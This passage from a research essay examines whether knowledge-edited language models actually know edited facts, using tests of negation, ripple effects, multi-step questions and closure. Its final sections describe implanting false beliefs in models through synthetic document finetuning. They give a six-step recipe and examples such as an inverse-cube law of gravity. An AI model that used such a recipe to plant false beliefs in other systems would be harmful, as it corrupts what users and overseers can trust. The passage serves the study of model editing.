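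The other weakness is that the edited model ought to accept every statement in the test. An edit that made the model answer "true" to everything would look like a success. Something like this may have happened with the EMMET method on Qwen2.5. On MQuAKE, the edited model produced the new object 38.2% of the time but scored 74.1% on the true-or-false questions. Adding statements with a third language, such as Spanish, would have exposed this problem.

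Multiple-choice questions don't reward indiscriminate agreement. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Llama-3-8B had to choose between its old answer and the new one. The paper calls it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. After edits with a method called RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time, not much above the 33.7% before the edits. With AlphaEdit there was no such gap (78.0% written, 79.4% chosen). This fits reasonably well with Liu and colleagues' finding that the same model, after AlphaEdit edits from ZsRE, called 70.9% of the new facts true. The gap between writing an answer and recognising it therefore comes from particular methods, and perhaps particular models, rather than from editing in general.

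### Overfitting to the new object

The best evidence for a link from subject to object comes from questions about something else entirely. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, made edits such as changing Microsoft's founder from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, and then asked questions like "When was Microsoft founded?" They measured the average probability of the new object, and they did include unedited models. These are their results for GPT-J:

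| Example question | Unedited | After ROME | After ROME with their fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63% | 54.15% | 10.18% |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.73% |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.60% | 26.13% | 8.93% |

A weakness with negation can't explain why the model gives "Steve Jobs" as a date. The same ROME edits ranked the new object above the old one on 99.3% of rewordings. Comparing the table's first two rows also shows that the edit attached "Steve Jobs" to "Microsoft" and hardly at all to "founder". Ordinary fine-tuning produced a different shortcut, raising the new object's probability to 56.5% on questions about other subjects with the same relation.

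Zhang and colleagues added rewordings of the new fact to the data that MEMIT used for each edit. The paraphrase score improved, but results on all their overfitting tests got worse, so a researcher who used only the paraphrase score would have chosen the wrong remedy. They suspect that the model had learned to give the new object however a sentence about the subject and relation was phrased. Adding other facts about the subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, did help.

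Their fix constrains the edit so that the model's internal activity and predictions resemble those of an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt. It cut the 54.15% to 10.18%, but performance on rewordings fell by about three points. Liu and colleagues included a version of MEMIT with this fix among their nine methods. On Multi-CounterFact, the share of negated questions that Llama answered with the target fell only slightly, from 69.4% to 66.9%, and true-or-false accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.4%. So a fix can make an edit much less indiscriminate about the subject without making the model better at judging whether the new fact is true.

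Researchers still use the tests of overfitting, for example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). Negation also causes trouble when researchers edit opinions rather than simple facts. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that every method it tested did worse on negated questions than on the questions used to measure the edit's basic success.

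### When the old answer comes back

Context can also make an edited model give the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one after certain added text. In their example, an edit to Llama-3-8B replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

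They put three kinds of text before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that contained it. With edits from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B passed the efficacy test every time after each of the methods below, yet the old answer often returned:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
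| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues had first tried the added text on edits made with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and they kept only cases where the old answer came back with at least one of the three. The figures therefore don't show how common the failure is among edits in general, but they do show that it happens, including with AlphaEdit, which played no part in the selection.

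A model can also abandon facts it learned in ordinary training when the context contradicts them. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* allows a rough comparison, because its multiple-choice experiment included questions preceded by a passage. After AlphaEdit edits, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time without a passage but only 5.9% of the time after a passage supporting the old one. The unedited model also usually followed the passage. A passage supporting the alternative to its original answer raised its choice of that alternative from 33.7% to 88.5%, so it kept its own answer in at most 11.5% of cases.

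The comparison isn't quite even, because the passages that changed the unedited model's answers were accurate and may have cued something it had partly learned. Still, users often want a model to follow a passage in the prompt, so doing so is weak evidence of ignorance, and holding on to a fact in the face of argument is a different ability. Xie and colleagues' repetitions are stronger evidence, because repeating "Paris" gives no reason to think the Eiffel Tower is there. The test still needs a control in which an unedited model is given "Rome" several times before a question about the tower.

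Xie and colleagues propose that, in the earlier layers, the added text weakens the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token. This makes sense for ROME, since words before the subject change its key and so may weaken the edit. They also propose that, in later layers, certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) bring the old answer to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Switching off the heads most associated with the old answer in ROME-edited Llama reduced that answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so these heads are probably not the whole explanation.

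The old answer can return only if some trace of it survives the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that a trace usually survives. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, on many edits and then applied it to edits outside the training set. When they zeroed 10% of the edited layer's weights in GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, the model again ranked the old object above the new one in 82% of cases. Across three models and two methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it.

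An edited model that sometimes gives the old answer may still know the new one. Someone who has recently moved house may write their old address on a form when distracted, and we would still say that they know where they live. We wouldn't say so if they did it whenever anyone mentioned their old street.

### Better tests, or something other than tests?

ROME's edits to GPT-J seem to show clearly that generalising across paraphrases isn't enough for knowing. A person who answered "Steve Jobs" however we asked who founded Microsoft, and also when asked what year it was founded, would have learned to say a name on cue. Knowing that Jobs founded Microsoft involves treating his name as the answer to that question but not to others, and treating the claim as incompatible with its denial. Paraphrases can't test for either, because they all have the same right answer.

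One could argue that knowing must be something other than behaviour, since Liu and colleagues say that passing their tests wouldn't guarantee that an edit rests on real meaning. If no pass is enough, perhaps "knowing" refers to whatever produces the behaviour, and the tests are only evidence of it. The masks and attention heads also seem to support this view, because they reveal an old fact that the standard scores missed.

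But researchers found all these failures from models' wrong answers to questions. Liu and colleagues learned from Qwen2.5's answers, not its weights, that it rejects many of the new facts. The work on attention heads explains wrong answers already observed, and without them there would be little reason to call the heads' activity a fault. Someone who defines knowing by behaviour can therefore accept every result here and add the new questions to the definition. The slogan on the ROME website included generalising "across contexts", which covers negated questions.

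I don't think adding negation and true-or-false questions amounts to redrawing the test after every counterexample, though it could look that way. Anyone who understands the sentence "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" could have listed those questions before the first edit, because the sentence's meaning determines their answers. That meaning doesn't determine what a model should do after reading "French" ten times, so there is less reason to include misleading context in the definition. It is also unclear whether any list of questions could be long enough.

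A richer definition also needs a passing standard. If that standard were perfect answers, unedited models would count as knowing very little. A more reasonable standard is that the model should handle the new fact about as well as it handles comparable facts from ordinary training. ROME's edits to GPT-J clearly fail this standard on questions about the same subject, where the new object's probability rose from under 1% to 54%. The negation results probably fail it too, though by less than the raw scores suggest, and some of the reversions under misleading context may not fail it at all. Under this standard, saying that a model "knows" an edited fact means only that it handles the fact about as well as its other facts. For a model that completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", that can be less than the word usually implies.

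## Testing what follows from the fact

When Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, he also changed leagues and moved to another country. Someone who could name his new club however we phrased the question, but still placed him in the French league, would have missed a consequence of the transfer. Since 2023, researchers have therefore also asked edited models about other facts that should change along with the edited one.

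Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They treat a model's knowledge as a set of fact triples. For an edit δ that changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o\*), the ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete so that its knowledge matches the world after the edit. Some edits have far more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in the city. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change little outside his family.

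### Six kinds of consequence

Nobody can list everything in R(δ), so Cohen and colleagues tested only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question. For an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, they work like this:

| Kind of question | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Make Prince a sibling of Carminowe too |
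| Compositionality I | Give Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still count Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
| Relation specificity | Leave Prince's mother unchanged |

The researchers wrote rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations. They built 4,000 edits from Wikidata, half of them recent and true and half false. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already state, so a wrong answer doesn't just reflect a gap elsewhere in the model's knowledge. For example, before asking who someone's siblings were after an edit changed their mother, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children.

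MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalisation was much harder, especially for well-known subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of these questions right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts that depend on the edited one. On GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME at logical generalisation (39.1% against 26.5%) but far worse at both kinds of composition, so drawing consequences doesn't seem to be a single ability.

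Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the model's weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average.

They also read 200 failures for each of several set-ups. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of the failures it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The edit had usually disturbed the dependent fact without correcting it. The scoring counts all of these as equally wrong, which undervalues the abstentions. A football fan who says "I'm not sure which league he's in now" has understood more about the transfer than one who says he's still in the French league.

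### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses multi-step questions to test whether a model's answers change when they depend on an edited fact. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question uses a chain of two to four triples, in which the object of one is the subject of the next.

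Some of the chains are strange. In one, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based in. The answer was Emeryville, the home of Pixar, but after the edits it should be Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact, and every unedited fact in the new chain, when asked directly. They wrote three versions of each multi-step question and gave a pass if the model got any of them right. These are the percentages for GPT-J on 3,000 chains:

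| GPT-J | Recalls every single fact | Multi-step question | Multi-step question, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model failed about 60% of the questions even though it could recall every fact they required, so we can't reasonably expect an edited model to answer them all correctly. But the edited models did much worse. If all of ROME's correct answers came from the 84.6% of chains where the model could recall every fact, it combined the facts successfully in about 9% of those chains, compared with 40.5% before editing. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code a new fact instead of integrating it.

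The comparison probably makes the unedited model look better at combining facts than it is. Newspapers often mention the Prime Minister's wife, so a model can learn who she is without combining two facts, whereas no newspaper has connected *WALL-E* with Beijing. *PokeMQA* (2023) addressed the related problem of right answers reached by a wrong route. It gives a model credit only if every intermediate answer also matches the correct chain.

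Results also depended on the kind of edit. Zhong and colleagues ran a second test with real changes, mostly new holders of political office. When the models wrote out their reasoning, MEND reached 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%, while ROME reached only 11.3%. The researchers suspect MEND happens to be good at editing relations such as "head of state".

### Reversed questions

A reversed question needs even less inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), some celebrities always appeared name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always description first. Each description fitted only one person. When the researchers gave a trained model the description from a name-first sentence and asked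 for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

Failing to state a fact in reverse looks worse than failing a multi-step question. Working out who the Prime Minister's wife is takes a second fact, but "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" arguably state the same fact. Someone who could state it in only one direction would seem to have learned a sentence rather than the fact.

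Models also have trouble reversing facts they learned in ordinary training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear the other way round. They reduced it by also training on reversed text in which names were kept intact. The type of training matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the model GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

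A ROME edit that works in only one direction shares this weakness with many facts that the model learned in ordinary training. That is a reason not to single out edited facts, though it could equally make us doubt that models know as much as we usually assume.

### Results from 2026

Recent experiments have had more mixed results. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons of cancer treatments from clinical trials, such as the finding that one drug combination, FULV, is inferior to another, IFL, at a certain stage of colon cancer treatment. It tested 12 ways of adding such findings to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how much accuracy changed.

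Continued training on the new findings raised accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the original question and 36 on rewordings. When the question named the two treatments in the opposite order, the gain fell to 19 points. Even that may overstate how well the model handles the reversal, since 43% of the comparisons in the benchmark found no difference between the treatments and so have the same answer in either order. When the model had to compare the treatments in its own words, the gain was close to zero. MEMOIR, which stores edits in an added memory, followed the same pattern, gaining 60 points on the original question, 51 on rewordings and 14 on the reversed order, but losing 1 point when the model used its own words.

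Models improved by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task when the prompt included the right evidence, so the open questions weren't simply too hard. Thede and colleagues also found the pattern outside medicine. On a set of changing Wikidata facts, MEMOIR gained 52.2 points on direct questions and lost 0.8 on multi-step ones.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* attributes much of this kind of failure to how researchers pose the questions. The usual test has the model continue a phrase such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", so it must produce the final answer immediately. The paper instead put multi-step questions to edited models as a user would in a chat, and another model scored how well each answer agreed with the new fact. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100, compared with 6.4 before editing. More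 than half of its answers got full marks and about a quarter got none. It had worked through the steps in writing in 81.3% of its correct answers.

The paper also explains why an edit alone doesn't determine how the model will answer such questions. Editing makes the model fit the edit sentence, but infinitely many possible models fit that sentence equally well and answer other questions differently. Which one results depends on the editing method and the model's existing abilities. Even the step size used in the search for a new value can matter. Lowering it in MEMIT reduced overfitting to the new object more than the fix Zhang and colleagues designed for that problem did.

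Training can also teach a model to use a new fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, wrote each new fact into a short story and generated questions that required the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answered with the story in its prompt, and another copy, which mostly saw only the question, learned to imitate the answers. For realistic changes, such as a new chief executive, Qwen3-32B then correctly answered 71.9% of questions that combined two or three new facts, and 99.0% when it could reason in writing. The training questions resembled the test questions, so the model had practised drawing consequences from these facts. But scores stayed high for question forms it hadn't seen in training.

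With deliberately false facts, written reasoning had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-step questions from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case, the model generated the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional, and reverted to the original fact. Training on written reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy to 83.0%.

Gao and colleagues also tested ROME on Qwen3-32B, and the results were very different from the 65.8 above. On realistic changes, the model answered the edit question correctly 90.3% of the time without written reasoning but only 5.3% with it. They had put all the edits into the model together, which ROME wasn't designed for, and the models, questions and scoring also differed between the two tests. It would be rash to draw a general conclusion about ROME from either test.

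### Closure and the platypus

Researchers can report all these scores without deciding how many consequences a model must draw before it counts as knowing the fact. Philosophers discuss this question as one of closure, the requirement that anyone who knows or believes something also knows or believes what follows from it. Fierro and colleagues turned two versions of closure into tests for language models.

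The strict version, which they base on work by the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, uses a demanding notion they write as belief⁺. A model believes⁺ a statement *p* if and only if

1. it believes *p*, meaning that it gives *p* high confidence relative to the alternatives;
2. for every *q* such that *p* ⇒ *q*, it believes *q*;
3. there is no *q* such that it believes *q* and *q* ⇒ ¬*p*.

It knows *p* if it believes⁺ *p* and *p* is true. (The demand for truth would exclude most edited facts from the outset, so only the demand for consequences matters here.)

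Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model agreed with the statement and said that platypuses have fur, as mammals do. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. This violates condition 3, so by the strict definition Llama-3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

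The looser version comes from J. L. Austin, who tied knowing to making correct and relevant assertions. It considers only relevant consequences, and the model has to believe most of them. In an appendix, Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold:

P(the model believes *q* | *p* ⇒ *q*) > 0.95.

They conclude that Llama-3 does know the fact in this sense, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time.

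That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the formula. The formula is about the share of consequences that the model believes, but their reason is about the share of mammals that don't lay eggs. A real test of the threshold would need a large sample of consequences, as Fierro and colleagues say themselves. Their example illustrates the two definitions but doesn't measure anything.

It's also doubtful that Llama-3 contradicted itself. "Mammals don't lay eggs" can mean that no mammal does, or that mammals typically don't, and a biology teacher who knows about the platypus might still say it in the second sense. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model did state the exception, writing that platypuses belong to the monotremes, a group of mammals that lay eggs. But its definition of a mammal listed live birth as a key characteristic and mentioned no exceptions.

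Condition 2 has a different weakness, which matters more for editing. "Platypuses have fur" follows from "platypuses are mammals" only when combined with another belief, that mammals have fur. Similarly, nothing about Messi's league follows from his club alone. A useful closure condition has to cover what follows from *p* together with the model's other beliefs, which is why Cohen and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues first checked that their models knew the other facts involved.

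### What closure costs

Under full closure, knowing a fact requires believing everything that follows from it, so no human knows anything. In standard logic, every logical truth follows from any statement, so a zoologist who knows that platypuses are mammals would have to believe every logical truth, including ones too long to read in a lifetime. Someone who believed all the consequences of their beliefs would be logically omniscient.

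Condition 3 is just as severe if we can combine a model's answers, as the platypus example does. Llama-3's two answers about eggs, combined with "platypuses are mammals", produce a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, including that Paris isn't in France. One mistake about egg-laying would then show that Llama-3 knows nothing, and the same would be true of anyone who has ever held inconsistent beliefs without noticing.

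More effort wouldn't remove the problem. The main formal theory of belief revision, called AGM after its three authors, describes an ideal reasoner who restores consistency after each new piece of information. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in their survey, *From Doyle to AGM*, that doing this exactly is co-NP-complete, so no known method stays efficient in every case as the number of beliefs grows. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) add in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it wouldn't even be sensible to try. A person who makes a puzzling observation thinks about it for a while and then gets on with other things, and a model with work to do should presumably behave similarly.

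Closure therefore needs limits, and setting them requires a standard of relevance. Fierro and colleagues admit that relevance is ambiguous, since *q* might be relevant to knowing *p* or to some task. They ask whether a model can know that Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. It seems to me that it can, because plenty of football fans know which clubs players belong to without ever having thought about where they live. His league is different, since a fan who didn't know it would seem not to fully understand what playing for the club involves.

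A model's behaviour can't settle such disagreements. It shows that the model got the league right and the city wrong, but not which of the two counts. A threshold of 95% doesn't help either until someone decides which consequences to include. Every statement has infinitely many, and most are trivial, such as "Platypuses are mammals or Paris is in Peru". Anyone could get a model past the threshold by adding more of these to the list. In RippleEdits, a two-step limit and rules for 54 relations determine which consequences are included, and both come from Cohen and colleagues' judgement about what ought to follow.

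As with negation, a defender of the behavioural definition could avoid an absolute standard by comparing edited facts with ordinary ones. MQuAKE comes close to this when it reports 7.4% for ROME against 40.5% for the unedited model. Someone still has to choose the questions, but the choice affects both kinds of fact. This comparison seems more informative than a fixed threshold, if we can tell which answers are right.

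### When nobody can say what follows

For many edits, we can't say what follows from the new fact. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with how researchers usually set up model editing, and several concern what an edited model should believe.

One difficulty is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. The raven paradox illustrates this. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple oddly seems to support it. How much support it gives depends on how many unobserved objects we think there are. If every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen, finding out that it's a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple adds almost no support. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. When an edited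 model draws a surprising conclusion, we would need to know its other beliefs before calling it a mistake.

Another problem is that a new fact may be true in many possible worlds. Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't favour any of these. Almeida and Casals give a similar case, adapted from a textbook. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots, so Massaguassú must be in Portugal. Then we learn that it's in Brazil. These beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine whether to give up John's birthplace, Pedro's, or the claim that they are compatriots.

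Cohen and colleagues ran into this difficulty with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Carminowe. In their example, Prince's mother should stay the same. But one of their rules for generating questions infers a person's mother from their sibling's mother, which would give Prince Carminowe's mother. Both results are reasonable. Siblings may share a mother, but the edit doesn't determine whether she is Prince's or Carminowe's.

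Edits also come without context. A person who reads "The Space Needle is in London" can consider who wrote it, what evidence they offer, and whether they are joking. An edited model gets only the sentence. Hase and colleagues point out that we sometimes want a model to accept whatever we tell it and sometimes want it to resist false claims, and these aims call for different behaviour. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome also leaves out whether the tower was moved or was always there. If engineers moved it last year, Paris has an empty site by the Seine and millions of old photographs are still accurate. If it was always in Rome, those photographs need another explanation. A model could sensibly answer questions about Paris in line with either story, but a test with a single answer key would mark one set of answers wrong.

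Some consequences are still certain. If Sunak is Prime Minister and Akshata Murty is Sunak's wife, then the Prime Minister's wife is Akshata Murty, whatever else is true. Tests like MQuAKE are best justified when they use consequences like this, which follow from only the edited fact and other facts that the edit clearly leaves unchanged.

### An artificial world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues built a world in which they could calculate exact answers for uncertain consequences too. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and decided which properties depend on which. A person's occupation, for example, depends on where they studied. They then generated 204 million tokens of text about this world, containing 100,000 true facts, and trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch only on this text. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

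For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It starts by treating every school as equally likely for a person and updates as it counts sentences:

P(school | person) = (1 + *n*) / (*K* + *N*),

where *n* is the number of sentences that place the person at that school, *N* is the number that place them at any school, and *K* is the number of possible schools. The probability of an occupation then comes from adding up over all schools:

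P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school | person).

An edit counts as extra sentences stating the new fact, either 1,000 or just enough to make it 95% probable. As an invented example, suppose an edit gives someone a 95% chance of having attended a new school, where 60% of people became politicians and 10% became film producers. There is still a 5% chance that she attended her old school, where 10% became politicians and 70% became producers. The probability that she is a politician is now 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575, and the probability that she is a producer is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13. In one of Hase and colleagues' cases, the most likely occupation of Grace Stone Coates should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician in this way.

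They edited the language model with a light form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. In cases where the edit should change the answer to a dependent question, the model agreed with the Bayesian answers this often:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A dependent fact about the same person | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The edited relation, for someone else | 0.91 | 0.90 |
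| The dependent relation, for someone else | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These edits are excellent by the usual standards, because the model always gives the new answer and its answers about other people hardly change. But it almost never changes the answers that depend on the edited fact. On those questions, the average difference between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

It's less clear that the edit caused the failure. A model that had memorised everyone's occupation separately, without learning that schools predict occupations, would produce the same row of 0.97 and 0.01. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small and lacks basic logical abilities, and that a larger one might do better. A useful control would be to introduce a new person, give only their school, and check whether the model predicts a suitable occupation. If it couldn't, the model would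 have had no learned link between school and occupation through which the edit could spread.

Even here, the right answer depends on a background assumption. The formula for occupations has no separate term for sentences about Coates's own job. This suits the artificial world, where a person's job comes from the typical jobs of people from their school. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have little reason to change their mind about her job on learning that she had gone to a different university. Hase and colleagues accept that other Bayesian models are possible. Their testbed measures exactly how far an edited model is from one rational reasoner, and a different rational reasoner might give different answers.

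### Failing to know or failing to reason

A model might know a fact and still reason badly with it, as people often do. A student can know both premises of an argument and miss the conclusion, and we would say that the student knew the premises but failed to combine them.

The reply is plausible, and an experiment could test it. For each edited fact, a researcher could ask about the fact directly, ask a multi-step question with no room for reasoning, ask it again with written reasoning, and ask it a third time with the new fact in the prompt. Different patterns would suggest different faults:

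| Fact asked directly | Answer only | With written reasoning | With the fact in the prompt | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Combining facts without writing them down |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model can't use the stored fact, or rejects it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Poor reasoning, or another missing fact |

The researcher should also score the other facts in the chain separately, and run the same tests on comparable facts from ordinary training. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses part of this design. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the whole two-step question separately, and it separates 240 questions where the edited fact comes first from 359 where it comes second. The order should matter for ROME, because a question where the edited fact comes second doesn't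 name that fact's subject, so the model has to work out the subject before the edit can have its intended effect.

Existing results fill in some of the table. Written reasoning raised ROME's score on MQuAKE from 7.4% to 19.9% but did not improve the unedited model's score, so some of the edited facts were present but the model had trouble using them without writing out its reasoning. This makes sense because once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", it can look up his wife as it would for any other name in the text. The remaining gap to the unedited model's 39.5% is harder to explain by poor reasoning, since both versions started with the same ability to reason.

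A baseline in Gao and colleagues' experiments supports the reply more strongly. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B only on direct questions about the new facts, so it had no practice in drawing consequences from them. On questions that combined several new facts, it answered 62.5% correctly without written reasoning and 84.4% with it. The errors that written reasoning removed, about 22 percentage points, therefore came from failures of reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

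The MedKIT results fit the reply less well. Once a model has learned that one of two cancer treatments is inferior, it needs hardly any inference to answer an open question about which works better, yet updated models improved little or not at all. They did improve when the evidence was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues' "Imagine that" prompts show a similar contrast. In both cases the models could reason well enough from a fact in the prompt, but not from the version stored by the update. If neither rephrasing the question nor writing out the steps ever gets a model to use the stored fact, there is little support for saying that it knows the fact but can't retrieve it, as when a name is on the tip of someone's tongue.

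With false facts, written reasoning makes it easier for a model both to combine a new fact with others and to detect that the new fact is absurd, so a change in the score is hard to interpret. When Qwen3-32B wrote that Thaw's marriage to Bhardwaj was fictional, it was reasoning rather well, and it scored lower because it rejected the edit. Researchers would need to run the experiment on plausible facts.

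Anyone who defines knowing by behaviour also has to decide whether the model may write out its reasoning before it answers. We usually accept that people know a fact even if they need pen and paper to work out what follows from it. By that standard, some edited models know considerably more than they appeared to in the 2023 tests.

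## Testing use in tasks and resistance to doubt

Someone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower and believed it had moved to Rome would book a flight to Rome without first being asked where the tower was. They would probably also keep the belief if a friend said it sounded unlikely. The tests described so far cover very little of this behaviour, because they mostly consist of direct questions about the edited fact or its consequences and don't challenge the model's answers.

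Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested both kinds of behaviour. Instead of asking whether or not a model has a fact, they asked how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, which they call belief depth. Belief depth has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it re-examines its answer or someone challenges it. Internal representation is whether the model's internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements. Slocum and colleagues mostly write of belief rather than knowledge, which avoids the awkwardness of saying that a model knows something false.

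### From plausible to absurd

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how hard they expected each to be to implant:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 |
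| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

High scores in the last grade mean little because the model had no knowledge of these events for the edit to override. The researchers had also often made up the falsehood by denying a surprising real event, so the unedited model already tended to treat it as plausible.

Each implanted fact here comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, so it is much more than a triple. One of the subtle facts is that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios, which come from a well-known number sequence. Its description names Dr. Elena Marconi as the discoverer and includes a study of 14 million trades and a Swiss hedge fund that has profited from the effect. Such descriptions partly answer Hase and colleagues' complaint that edits arrive without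 context. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

### Prompts, edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting these facts. For the first, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and kept the most convincing one. For the second, they broke each description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on machine-written documents that take the fact for granted. The recipe has six steps:

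1. Write the description of the false world and list its key claims.
2. Have a language model list types of document in which the claims could appear, such as news articles and textbooks.
3. Have it propose specific documents of each type.
4. Have it write every document in full, at about 500 tokens each, then criticise and revise the draft.
5. Put the same short tag at the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
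6. Train the model to predict all this text, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

The 40,000 documents come to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact to generate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a recent version of the recipe. It starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea yields between one and ten documents.

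The tag in step 5 prevents a side effect. If *g* is the tag and d₁ to d_L are the tokens of a document, training minimises

−Σⱼ log P(dⱼ | *g*, d₁, …, dⱼ₋₁).

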